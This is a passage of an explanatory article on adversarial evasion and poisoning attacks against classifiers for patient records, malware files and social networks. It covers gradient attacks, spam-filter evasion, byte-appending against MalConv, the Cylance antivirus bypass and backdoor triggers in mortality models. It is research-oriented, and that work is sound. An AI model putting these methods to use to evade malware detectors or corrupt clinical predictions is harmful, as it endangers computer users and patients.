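# Adversarial examples in electronic health records, malware detection and online social network analysis

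## What an evasion attack is, and how records, programs and networks differ from images

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a trained machine-learning model give a wrong output. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had labelled the picture correctly now mislabels it. Researchers described the same weakness in spam filters as early as 2004, and have since looked for it in many other classifiers, including those for hospital records, software files and social media accounts. Besides fooling the model, an altered record must still look like a patient's, an altered program must still run, and an altered account must still pass for a real one.

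An attack that alters the input to a finished model and leaves its training data alone is an evasion attack.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

A classifier takes an input x, written as a list of numbers, computes a score for every possible class and outputs the class with the highest score. The attacker looks for a change δ such that the classifier mislabels x + δ, while δ stays inside a limit known as the perturbation budget. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set this out in a standard form. Let h(x, i) be the score for class i, and let t be the class the attacker wants. The attacker then minimises, over all permitted δ,

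F(x + δ) = [highest h(x + δ, i) among classes i other than t] − h(x + δ, t).

F measures how far the highest-scoring other class is ahead of t. When F falls below zero, the classifier outputs t and the attack has succeeded. An attacker who wants some margin can require F to be below −κ for a chosen positive κ. With two classes, such as malicious and harmless, there is only one wrong label. With more classes, a targeted attack fixes t in advance, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label.

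The form of the budget depends on the type of data. For images it is usually a bound on the size of δ, such as a rule that no pixel may change by more than a small ε. For programs, Pierazzi and colleagues give each feature its own lower and upper bound, because an attacker can often add something to a program but cannot safely remove it. *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2022) counts changed entries, so a budget of six allows at most six changed entries. The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attacked inputs that are misclassified, which means little unless the budget is reported with it.

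How the attacker finds δ depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute the gradient, which shows the direction to change each input number to increase the model's error. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a one-step method that uses this information, the fast gradient sign method. It sets δ = ε · sign(gradient), so every pixel moves by ε in the direction that increases the error. On a standard set of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, the method raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%, although a person can still read the digits easily.

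In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. If these include scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and observing how the score changes. If they are only labels, the attacker can trace the boundary where the label changes. The US standards institute NIST (2025) reports in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That many queries are easy to make against a virus scanner the attacker can install at home, but much harder against a model running inside a hospital's record system. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge of how it works, and try the result on the real target. This takes few or no queries to the target, and it can work because different models often make the same mistakes.

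Grey-box access, as NIST calls it, falls between these cases. The attacker may know, for example, which features a model uses but not the weights it puts on them. NIST singles out cybersecurity and healthcare as fields where this matters, because in those fields a separate step usually computes the features before they reach the model. White-box results are best read as a worst case, since most attackers will have less information.

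### Evasion and poisoning

A poisoning attack alters the data on which a model is trained. In medicine it is easy to confuse with evasion, because one of the most striking results on patient records comes from a poisoning attack. Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, studied models that predict whether a patient will die in hospital, using the records of 21,139 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, a public research database. They designed a trigger, a fixed pattern of small additions to a patient's measurements, and added it to a few randomly chosen training records of survivors. They relabelled those patients as having died and trained three common types of model on the altered data. Adding the same trigger to a new survivor's record then made the models predict death.

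The abstract reports an average success rate of 97% with less than 5% of the data poisoned. The experiments poisoned 1% to 5% of the data, and success rose with both the share poisoned and the strength of the trigger. Attacks in the opposite direction, which made the model predict survival for patients likely to die, succeeded about as often. The poisoned models performed as before on untouched records, so a hospital that checked only accuracy would not have detected the attack.

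This attacker needs no knowledge of the model and computes no gradients, but does need access to the training data, including the labels, and later to the target patient's record. An evasion attacker needs access only to the record. A follow-up by Joe, Park and colleagues, *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (2022), used the pattern of missing measurements as the trigger. It reached 98% on one linear model with 0.4% of the training data poisoned, compared with the 3% it reports the earlier method needed. *BadCLM* (2024) applied the idea to clinical language models. None of these numbers measures how easily an attacker can fool a model trained on clean data.

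### What the three kinds of model take in

An electronic health record (EHR) stores a patient's measurements, diagnosis and treatment codes, and notes over time. The mortality models that Joe and colleagues attacked predict death or survival from 17 measurements, such as temperature and oxygen saturation, arranged in hourly slots over the first 48 hours of intensive care. Other models use medical codes, the standard labels for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. Bao and colleagues used one that predicts heart failure from a patient's 4 to 200 past visits, each recorded as a selection from 4,130 possible diagnosis codes.

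*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 71% of US hospitals reported using predictive AI integrated with their health records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. *Are hospitals actually using AI?*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that hospitals most often used it to predict risks for inpatients, and that its use for billing had grown by 25 percentage points in a year.

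A malware classifier labels a file malicious or harmless, often before anyone has opened it. Much of the research uses EMBER, a collection released in 2018 with data on 1.1 million Windows program files. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) lists the features an EMBER model uses, which include the file's size, the number of functions it imports, fields from its header and a histogram of its byte values. EMBER's makers claimed a detection rate above 92.99% with fewer than one false alarm per thousand harmless files. Its successor, *EMBER2024* (2025), covers more than 3.2 million files in six formats. Other classifiers rely on what a program does when it runs. Bao and colleagues tested one that used 5,000 yes-or-no signatures of behaviour that experts had picked.

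A social network model takes accounts and the links between them as input. A typical task is to label an account as a person or a social bot, meaning an account that software runs wholly or in part. Many such models are graph neural networks (GNNs), which combine an account's own features, drawn from its profile and posts, with those of the accounts it is linked to. Repeating this step brings in neighbours of neighbours. Because accounts have these neighbours and photographs don't, an attacker can sometimes change an account's label by changing its neighbours rather than the account itself.

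### Where the comparison with images breaks down

An attacker can change a pixel's value slightly, from 120 to 121, but a diagnosis code is either in the record or not, and there is no value halfway between asthma and diabetes. A gradient may still show which changes would help, but the attacker cannot take a small step in that direction and has to choose among whole changes. For a single visit, there are about 7 × 10^18 ways to pick six codes out of 4,130. Bao and colleagues class the task as NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly.

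But attackers do not need to solve every case. Bao and colleagues used gradients to rank the codes and then searched only among the top few. With at most six changes, their method flipped 94% of the heart-failure predictions, using an average of 20 queries per patient. A greedy search without gradients flipped 84% and needed 58,000 queries. A black-box variant of their method also reached 94%, with about 7,100 queries. Discreteness therefore makes the search awkward but gives little protection against an attacker who has the gradients. However, the method is "domain-agnostic" by design and applied no medical rules, so the 94% may include changes to codes that a doctor would not believe.

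Features in a health record also depend on one another. A patient's height should not change during a stay in intensive care, while blood pressure may change a lot. The random noise researchers add to images would make the recorded height rise and fall from hour to hour. To avoid this, Joe and colleagues estimated, for each measurement, a covariance matrix C that records how its 48 hourly values vary together. They used it to generate their triggers and measured a trigger's size as √(tᵀC⁻¹t), the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a change as large when that measurement seldom changes that way. They held this distance to 2, whereas plain random noise would average 6.89. About 57% of the values in the data are missing, and they left those values missing. Their method still treats the 17 measurements as independent, so a trigger can combine two changes that would not occur together in a body.

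In programs and networks, too, a single change can alter several features. Adding data to a file changes both its size and its byte histogram, and adding a link to a social network changes the link counts of the two accounts it connects.

This depends on the distinction between problem space and feature space, which the image literature could mostly ignore. The problem space is the set of real objects, such as programs, patient records, or accounts with their links and posts. The feature space is the set of numerical vectors a model takes as input, and the feature mapping is the function that converts objects into vectors. With images the two spaces nearly coincide, because a list of pixel values already is a picture, so an attacker who finds a vector that fools the model also has an image that fools it.

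A byte histogram, by contrast, records how often each byte occurs but not where, so many different files share one histogram, and most of them would not run. Many feature vectors correspond to no file at all, such as one that combines a size of 200 bytes with 10,000 imported functions. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that the mapping from programs to features is typically neither invertible nor differentiable. The attacker therefore has to alter a real program and recompute its features to see the effect, and a change made for the sake of one feature usually alters others. Researchers took some years to specify what the altered program must satisfy beyond still working.

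Patient records fall somewhere in between. A list of codes is close to the model's input, so converting a vector back into a record is simple in theory. The hard part is getting the codes entered.

The size of a change is also a less useful measure for records and programs than for images. In image research, a small limit on the size of a change is a proxy for whether a person would see the same thing before and after. Goodfellow and colleagues argued, reasonably, that an ordinary 8-bit image discards all differences below 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not react to anything smaller. Codes and bytes have no such threshold. Altering one byte can stop a program from starting, while adding a megabyte of unused data may not affect its behaviour. Adding one code to a health record can label a healthy patient as diabetic. Joe and colleagues call the image-style measures "utterly inappropriate"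 for health records, which seems right. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2018) goes further and describes billing codes that are each truthful but together bring an abnormally high payment. The attacker has entered nothing false, so a reviewer who checks the codes one at a time will find nothing wrong.

### A worked example

The effect of this can be seen in a very simple model, the linear classifier. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results, and outputs one label if the total is positive and the other if it is negative.

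If a linear model gives each of an image's 10,000 pixels a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, an attacker can lower each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and raise each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but together the 10,000 changes lower it by 1. An image that scored 0.7 now scores −0.3 and gets the wrong label. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that adversarial examples exist because the total effect grows with the number of pixels, even when the largest change to any one pixel stays fixed. They tested this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.25 (ε = 0.25), the error rate rose to 99%.

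Suppose a patient record has a score of 1.5, where a positive score means high risk. The attacker can alter only three codes, which would lower the score by 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. With a budget of two changes, the attacker can lower the score by at most 1.3, to 0.2, so the label stands and the record is provably safe. With a budget of three, the attacker can lower it by 1.6, to −0.1, and the label flips. If the attacker cannot alter the code worth 0.3, the record is safe even with a budget of three.

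How easy a model is to attack here depends on which entries an attacker can alter and how much weight the model puts on them. The length of the input, which was decisive for the image, matters little. A model with 4,130 codes is no easier to attack than one with 50 if the attacker can alter only the same three codes in both.

### Who could make the changes

In American healthcare, the people who write a patient's record are often paid on the basis of it. Finlayson and colleagues describe how hospitals and physicians "upcode", picking the diagnosis and procedure codes that allow the highest bill, while insurers spend heavily on software to catch them. They suggest that upcoding is arguably already an adversarial attack on reimbursement algorithms. They also note that an insurer could gain by nudging a diagnostic model towards refusal.

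A malware author has full control of the file and doesn't need anyone else's cooperation. Someone running a bot controls its posts, profile and the accounts it follows, but has much less control over which real people follow it back.

| Domain | Object | Who can change it | What must be preserved | Who might attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | Measurements, medical codes and notes for one patient | Clinicians, coders and billing staff; an intruder with write access | Values and codes that fit together and that a clinician or auditor would believe | A provider seeking higher payment; an insurer seeking to refuse a claim; someone who wants to harm a patient |
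| Malware detection | A program file | Its author, or anyone who repackages it | A file that still runs and still does its malicious work | Malware authors and distributors |
| Social networks | An account with its profile, posts and links | The account's operator; in part, the accounts linked to it | An account that looks plausible and still reaches its audience | Operators of bots, spammers, people spreading false news |

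## 2004 to 2019: spam filters, malicious PDFs and malware classifiers

Spammers were rewriting their messages to get past filters years before anyone described adversarial examples in image networks. In the early 2000s the standard spam filter was naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier that weighs the words in a message. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, recount that these filters worked well until spammers learned to insert ordinary words and break up suspicious ones with punctuation. Each time engineers adjusted the filters by hand, spammers found new tricks.

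### Spam filtering as a game

Dalvi and colleagues wanted a filter that could make these adjustments by itself, so they modelled the contest as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Each side knows the other's costs and rewards.

A naive Bayes filter gives every word a weight,

LO(xᵢ) = log [ P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate) ],

which is positive for words that are more common in spam and negative for words that are more common in legitimate email. The filter adds these weights to the overall log odds of spam and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on the cost of mistakes. If blocking a legitimate email is ten times as bad as letting a spam through, the filter should block a message only when it is more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as not. If it is a thousand times as bad, the required odds rise to about 500 to 1.

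The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of word changes that brings the total below the threshold, and makes those changes only if their cost is less than the value of getting through. A spammer would not, for example, change an email so much that it no longer sells the product. Finding the lowest-cost set is NP-hard in general, but Dalvi and colleagues could approximate it as closely as they liked. The problem is easy when the spammer can only add words and every word has the same cost, because it is then best to add the words with the most negative weights first.

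The filter can anticipate this. When a message x′ arrives, it may be a different spam message that the spammer has disguised as x′. The filter therefore replaces its estimate of how often spam looks like x′ with

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam),

where the sum runs over every message x that the spammer would send as x′, including x′ itself if the spammer would leave it unaltered.

The researchers tested both strategies on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With the cost ratio set at ten, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate email. In a harder version, where the spammer replaced words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages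 and the adversary-aware filter missed 164.

The recovery is impressive, but it assumes that the filter was built with exact knowledge of the spammer's costs and strategy, and that the spammer did not know the filter had changed. When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter adapt to each other repeatedly, the two sides did not reach an equilibrium. Words that spammers added became signs of spam, so spammers dropped them. The same words then looked innocent again, and spammers went back to using them.

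### Learning a filter's weak points by queries

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that real spammers rarely know how a filter works. But spammers can send test emails to an account that the filter protects and see which ones arrive. Lowd and Meek asked how many such queries a spammer would need to find a version of a spam message that passes with few changes, starting from one email that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. The spammer does not have to reconstruct the whole filter to do this.

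For a linear filter with continuous features, they proved that an attacker can estimate every weight to any chosen precision with polynomially many queries. The lowest-cost attack then changes only the feature with the most weight relative to the cost of changing it.

Words are harder, since each is either present or absent. Even finding out whether a given word can ever affect the decision is NP-complete. Lowd and Meek showed that the attacker doesn't need to know which words matter. Their algorithm treats the legitimate email as the spam message plus a long list of changes. It drops unnecessary changes, replaces two changes with one where it can, and stops when it can do neither. If all changes count equally, the result has at most twice the minimum number of changes. This is because if a version with fewer than half as many changes existed, one of its changes would lower the spam score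 more than some pair of the current changes, and the algorithm would already have made the swap.

They tried this on two linear filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. The attacker could add or disguise words from a list of 23,000 English words, or from shorter lists of 1,000. With the long list, the median attack changed 23 words to pass the naive Bayes filter and 10 to pass the maximum entropy filter. The median number of queries was 261,000 for the first and 119,000 for the second. The shorter lists cut the median to between 9,000 and 25,000 queries, but the attacker had to change a few more words. More than half of the successful attacks changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed, and the worst changed 50% more.

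These results exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a first word that mattered, which made up 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against the maximum entropy model. Lowd and Meek also designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse rather than to save queries. Even so, it showed that an attacker who sees only whether a message is blocked or delivered can do nearly as well as one who knows every weight, at least against a linear filter.

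### Gradient descent on a classifier's score

Methods like these worked only for linear classifiers and a few related types. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) extended the attack to any classifier whose score changes smoothly with its input, including support vector machines (SVMs, which separate two classes by the widest possible margin) and neural networks.

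The classifier gives each sample x a score g(x) and labels it harmless if the score is negative and malicious otherwise. The attacker starts from a malicious sample x⁰ and modifies it to minimise g(x), keeping the amount of change, d(x, x⁰), within the budget d_max. Biggio and colleagues had the attacker push the score as low as the budget allows, because a defender could catch a sample that barely passes as harmless by moving the threshold slightly.

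The attacker uses gradient descent. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of the score g, moves x a short distance in the direction that lowers g fastest, and returns x to the edge of the permitted region if it has left. If the features are whole numbers, the attacker instead makes the permitted change that best matches the gradient.

Gradient descent can fail here in a way that is easy to overlook. A classifier learns from examples, and in parts of the feature space where there were none its score may be almost anything. Descent can wander into such a region and stop at a point where the score is still positive, or where an attacker with only an estimate of g has little reason to trust it. Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulls the sample towards known harmless files. The attacker now minimises

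F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h),

where x₁ to xₙ are harmless samples. Each exponential is close to 1 when x lies near the harmless sample xᵢ and fades to 0 with distance, at a rate that h controls. The number λ sets the strength of the pull, and λ = 0 gives back the plain attack. They call the extra term the mimicry component.

They illustrated the difference with a handwritten 3 that the attacker wants a linear SVM to label as a 7. Without mimicry, the classifier soon mislabels the image, though it looks little like a 7. With mimicry, the score falls more slowly, and the image becomes a visible mixture of the two digits.

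The main experiment used malicious PDF files. The classifiers counted how often each of about 100 structural keywords occurred in a file. Removing an object from a PDF is likely to corrupt it, but adding one is fairly easy, so the attacker could only raise the counts. Formally, x⁰ ≤ x for every feature, where x⁰ is the original file and x is the modified one. This constraint may be the most influential detail in the paper, since later work on malware used the same add-only rule. The budget d_max, which limited how many keywords the attacker could add, went up to 50.

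Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious files from a public collection and 500 harmless ones from the web. They trained each classifier on half the files, tested it on the other half, and averaged the results over five random splits. They set each classifier to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files and measured how many malicious ones it missed.

An attacker with full knowledge evaded the linear SVM almost every time by adding only 5 to 10 keywords. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the attack raised the count of the most useful keyword to the cap of 100, then moved on to the next. SVMs with curved boundaries were somewhat harder to evade. Neural networks appeared much more robust than they were, because their score was nearly flat far from the boundary and plain gradient descent stopped after a few steps. The mimicry term gave the descent a direction, and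 the attack then evaded the networks far more often. Against the linear SVM, the same term weakened the attack by leading it along a less direct path.

In the limited-knowledge test, the attacker knew the features and the type of classifier but had neither its parameters nor its training data. The attacker collected 100 other files, labelled them using the target classifier, trained a substitute on them and designed the attack against the substitute. Without mimicry, the success rate was only slightly lower than with full knowledge, even though the substitute was trained on a fifth as many files as the target. However, both training sets came from the same pool of 1,000 files, which probably made the substitute more similar to the target than a real attacker's would be.

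### The same year in image research

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied how image networks represent their inputs. They had expected that a tiny change to a picture x could not alter its label. To test this, they looked for the smallest change r, measured by its length ‖r‖₂, for which the network gives a chosen wrong label to x + r while every pixel stays within its valid range. Biggio and colleagues had instead fixed the amount of change and minimised the score.

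The researchers were able to make every network they tried mislabel every image they tried. In one set of examples, AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled a series of unrelated pictures as ostriches after changes that are hard to see. The researchers called the altered images "adversarial examples", and the whole field adopted the name.

Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the targeted networks' accuracy to zero.

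Szegedy and colleagues also found that some adversarial examples carry over to other networks. Examples made for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units fooled one with two layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time, and the rate in the opposite direction was 6.6%. Larger random noise fooled neither. Some adversarial examples fooled networks trained on entirely separate data.

Szegedy and colleagues found that linear models were vulnerable as well as deep networks, which would not have surprised anyone who had followed the earlier work on linear spam filters. Yet Goodfellow and colleagues noted that many readers took the image results as evidence of a flaw peculiar to deep networks. The new finding in 2013 was that very small changes could fool the most accurate image classifiers available.

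### Android apps and the add-only rule

Research on image networks soon led to new attacks on malware classifiers. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) adapted an image attack to Android apps, using the DREBIN dataset.

Arp and colleagues introduced DREBIN, which is both a dataset and a classifier. The dataset covers 129,013 apps, of which 5,560 are malicious. It describes each app by 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions the app requests, the hardware it uses, the sensitive functions it calls and the network addresses in its code. Any given app lacks most of these features, and the average malicious app has 62. All the features are static, meaning software can extract them without running the app. The dataset also includes the malicious apps themselves, as *Effectiveness of Adversarial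 Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) notes, so researchers can in principle alter a real app and not just its list of features.

The DREBIN classifier is linear. For each decision, it lists the features that contributed most and their weights, as *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) describes. Arp and colleagues reported that it missed 6.1% of malware at a 1% false alarm rate.

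Grosse and colleagues trained neural networks on the same features. Their reference network, with two layers of 200 units, reached about 98% accuracy. The attack computes how much each absent feature would raise the "harmless" score and adds the one with the largest effect. It then recomputes, because each addition changes the gradients. It stops when the network gives the wrong label, when no addition would help, or after 20 additions.

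As with PDFs, the attacker could only add features, not remove them. Grosse and colleagues also required the added features to come from the app's manifest, the file in which an Android app declares its components and permissions. They reasoned that an extra declaration there does not interfere with what the app does.

The attack's success rate ranged from 35% to 84%, depending on the network's size and the share of malware in its training batches. (The paper's text gives 50% as the minimum, but its table of results includes two networks at 35% and 37%.) For the reference network, the rate was between 63% and 69% at the training settings the researchers used for comparison, and the attack added about 14 or 15 features on average. When they retrained that network on manifest features alone, so that its decisions depended entirely on the kind of feature the attacker could add, the attack succeeded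 in up to 99% of cases.

The manifest rule also limits the attack, which has no effect on classifiers that take their features from an app's code. *Android HIV* (2018) targeted such features by repackaging apps, and reported that detection rates fell from 97% to 1% for DREBIN and from 96% to 1% for MaMaDroid, a classifier based on the app's code.

### Networks that read raw bytes

Designing features by hand takes expertise, and by 2017 researchers were training networks to read a program file directly as a sequence of bytes. The best known of these networks is MalConv, by Raff and colleagues. It takes up to 2 million bytes of a Windows program and converts each byte into a list of eight numbers. It then scans the file in separate 500-byte windows with 128 filters, each trained to respond to some pattern. MalConv keeps only each filter's strongest response across the file, so at most 128 of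 the roughly 4,200 windows can influence the final decision.

An attacker can exploit this design by adding bytes to the file that trigger a stronger response than the original content. The added bytes then replace that content in the decision, even though they have no function in the program.

Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, were, to their knowledge, the first to attack such a network at the level of bytes. They trained their own copy of MalConv on half of a set of 13,195 files, 9,195 of them malicious, and attacked 200 malicious files from the other half. They could add at most 10,000 bytes to the end of each file, less than 1% of the network's input. Bytes, like medical codes, cannot change by small steps, so they computed the gradient for the eight numbers the network uses to represent each byte, and used it to choose among the 256 possible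 byte values.

When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, the attack succeeded on 60% of the files, while random bytes had little effect. Kolosnjaji and colleagues acknowledged that their small dataset and a lower limit on file size may have made evasion easier. However, they did not alter the first bytes of a file, to which the network was most sensitive, and doing so might have raised the success rate.

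Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018) repeated the test at the scale of a commercial product in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*. They trained MalConv on 12.5 million files and compared it with a version trained on the public EMBER collection and one trained on only 8,598 files. They then attacked the models with 400 malicious files modified using a version of the one-step fast gradient method.

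| Added bytes | Model trained on 8,598 files | EMBER model | Model trained on 12.5 million files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 13% | 13% |
| 2,000 | 2% | 18% | 30% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 26% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 33% | 71% |

The model with the most training data was the easiest to fool, but this doesn't show that the small model was safe. The small model was much less accurate (73%, against 89% for the large one), and Kolosnjaji and colleagues had evaded a network trained on a similarly small set 60% of the time by refining the bytes over up to 20 rounds. A single step was probably too crude for the small model. Either way, a success rate from a small academic dataset is a poor guide to the rate against a production model, and may be too high or too low.

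This kind of attack could not have worked on 13% of a sample of 200 malicious files. Those files were already longer than the 2 million bytes that MalConv reads, so it would not have read anything added at the end.

*Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019) found that MalConv had learned to give weight to parts of a Windows file that carry no information about whether it is malicious, which partly explained the network's vulnerability. Changing a few bytes was enough to evade it on most of the files tested. Evasion is harder for attackers without access to the gradients. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024), a trial-and-error search that inserted 10,000 bytes lowered the accuracy of an undefended MalConv from 94.2% to 85.0%.

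### Whether the altered files still ran

All of these success rates count wrong labels. The main malware studies offer much thinner evidence that the altered files still worked.

| Study | What the attack altered | Grounds for believing the file still works |
|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues | Keyword counts of PDF files | Adding objects to a PDF is easy; no rebuilt PDF reported |
| Grosse and colleagues | Feature lists of Android apps | Extra manifest entries should not affect the app's code |
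| Kolosnjaji and colleagues | Bytes at the end of Windows files | The program does not use the added bytes; no test run reported |
| Suciu and colleagues | Bytes at the end of Windows files | The added bytes lie outside the program's defined boundaries |

The argument is stronger for the Windows files, where the researchers chose actual bytes, than for the PDFs and Android apps, where they chose numbers and assumed that a matching file could exist. But in each case the argument rests on the file format, and none of these success rates depends on whether a program ran. Pierazzi and colleagues examined this gap in 2019.

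### The bypass of a commercial antivirus product

In July 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, announced that they had fooled CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product built around machine learning and made by BlackBerry's subsidiary Cylance. They had analysed how the product extracted features from a file and scored them, and found that it was strongly biased in favour of a particular video game. Adding text from the game to a malicious file made the product treat the file as harmless, with no change to the malicious code. According to SC Media, the bias arose because Cylance had whitelisted some of the game's files, possibly to prevent false alarms.

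The researchers called this a "universal bypass". They said, in TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, that it worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. Even as self-reported figures, these are remarkable beside the academic results, because the target was a commercial product and the method needed no gradient once the researchers had found the bias. Suciu and colleagues had tried a similar attack on MalConv, adding bytes from harmless files, but it succeeded at most 9% of the time. Copying harmless content seems to work well only when a model gives that content unusually high weight.

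In a press report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Ashkenazy said the bypass was, as far as he knew, a "world-first, proven global attack" on a security company's machine learning. It may have been the first public case of an attack on this kind of antivirus product. The underlying idea was much older, and spammers were doing something similar before 2004 when they padded their emails with innocent words.

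Skylight published its report on 18 July without first informing Cylance. In *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, Loeb (2019) criticised this as a departure from normal practice. The researchers did withhold the name of the game to give Cylance time to respond. Cylance disputed that the bypass was universal but acknowledged a vulnerability. The company said it had fully fixed the problem and sent the update to customers automatically. Its statement appears in a public notice by Jonathan Spring of the CERT Coordination Center, which catalogues software flaws. The notice dates the fix to 21 July.

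## 2018 and 2019: the first attacks on models of patient records

The first attack on a model of patient records appeared in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2018). They used the attack to find the entries where a small alteration most easily changes a model's prediction, reasoning that hospital staff should check those entries twice. Malware researchers of these years were instead concerned with criminals. Sun, Tang and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to fool this kind of model with medical data.

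### A patient as a grid of numbers

The records came from MIMIC-III, which covers the intensive-care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from 2001 to 2012. Watson and Al Moubayed report in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning* that it holds 53,423 adult admissions of 38,597 patients, with an average of 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory results per admission. Few hospital datasets of this size are open to researchers, so much of the work on patient records, including the poisoning attacks of Joe and colleagues, uses data from this one hospital.

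Sun and colleagues turned each stay into a grid with 19 rows and 48 columns. Six rows hold vital signs, such as heart rate and blood pressure, and thirteen hold laboratory results, such as sodium and creatinine. Each column is one hour, with the most recent last. They filled missing values with the patient's average for that measurement, and replaced each extreme value with the one before it. They cut long stays to the final 48 hours and padded short ones with a filler value. They then rescaled each measurement so that its lowest value in the dataset became 0 and its highest became 1. This gave 37,559 grids, 11.1% of them from patients who died.

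The model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the columns in order and updates an internal memory at each hour. It outputs two scores, one for "alive" and one for "deceased", and predicts the outcome with the higher score. Its AUC was 0.909, which means that for a randomly chosen patient who died and a randomly chosen patient who survived, the model gives the higher risk to the one who died about 91% of the time.

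The model's individual predictions were worse than that suggests. Sun and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of deaths and survivals, although survivors are far more common, and it predicted death too often. Of the patients it predicted would die, 59% survived. Their figures imply that it wrongly predicted death for about one survivor in seven before any attack.

### Looking for a few small changes

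The attack starts from a real grid X and looks for an altered grid X′ with a different prediction. For a patient whom the model expects to survive, it minimises

max{ h(X′, alive) − h(X′, deceased), −κ } + λ Σ |X′ᵢⱼ − Xᵢⱼ|.

The first part is the lead of "alive" over "deceased", as in the standard form of an evasion attack, with the margin κ usually set to 0. The second part, an L1 penalty, adds up the sizes of all the changes. The number λ sets how much a change must lower the lead to be worth making.

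Each round of the attack first moves every entry slightly in the direction that reduces the lead. It then shrinks every change by λ and cancels any change smaller than λ. With λ = 0.01, for example, a change of 0.03 becomes 0.02 and a change of 0.004 disappears. The rounds continue until the prediction flips. A penalty on squared changes would barely penalize very small changes, so the attack would spread them over the whole grid.

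Sun and colleagues repeated this with several values of λ and kept the altered grid with the lowest √(m² + 2p²), where m is the largest single change and p is the share of entries altered. Altering 3% of the entries by up to 0.15 gives 0.16, while altering 30% by up to 0.05 gives 0.43, so they would keep the first grid even though its largest change is three times as big.

In image research, the second grid would usually be the better attack because many faint changes are harder to see than a few strong ones. Sun and colleagues preferred few changes because altering many entries together can make the record show a new illness, as when an attack adds both hypertension and heart failure to the record of someone who had neither. They also needed the attack to show which readings a nurse should repeat, which it could not do if it altered every entry a little.

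The attacks targeted only patients whom the model had classified correctly. Altering 3% of the entries, or about 27 of the 912 numbers in a grid, could flip the prediction to "deceased" for more than half of the patients it expected to live. Each entry changed by less than 0.15 of the scaled range, and the average change was below 0.02. Most of the altered entries were in the last few hours, to which the LSTM gave more weight.

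Flipping a prediction from "deceased" to "alive" took larger changes than the reverse. One likely reason is that balanced training had already pushed many survivors' scores close to the boundary.

### How large is 0.15?

The study gives no ranges in clinical units, so it is hard to judge whether a change of 0.15 of the range is small, but its rule for extreme values limits how large the change can be. Sun and colleagues found the quartiles of each measurement, the two values that enclose the middle half of all readings, and discarded any reading that lay beyond a quartile by more than 1.5 times the distance between the two. The remaining readings can span at most four times that distance, so a change of 0.15 of the range is at most 0.6 times the distance between the quartiles.

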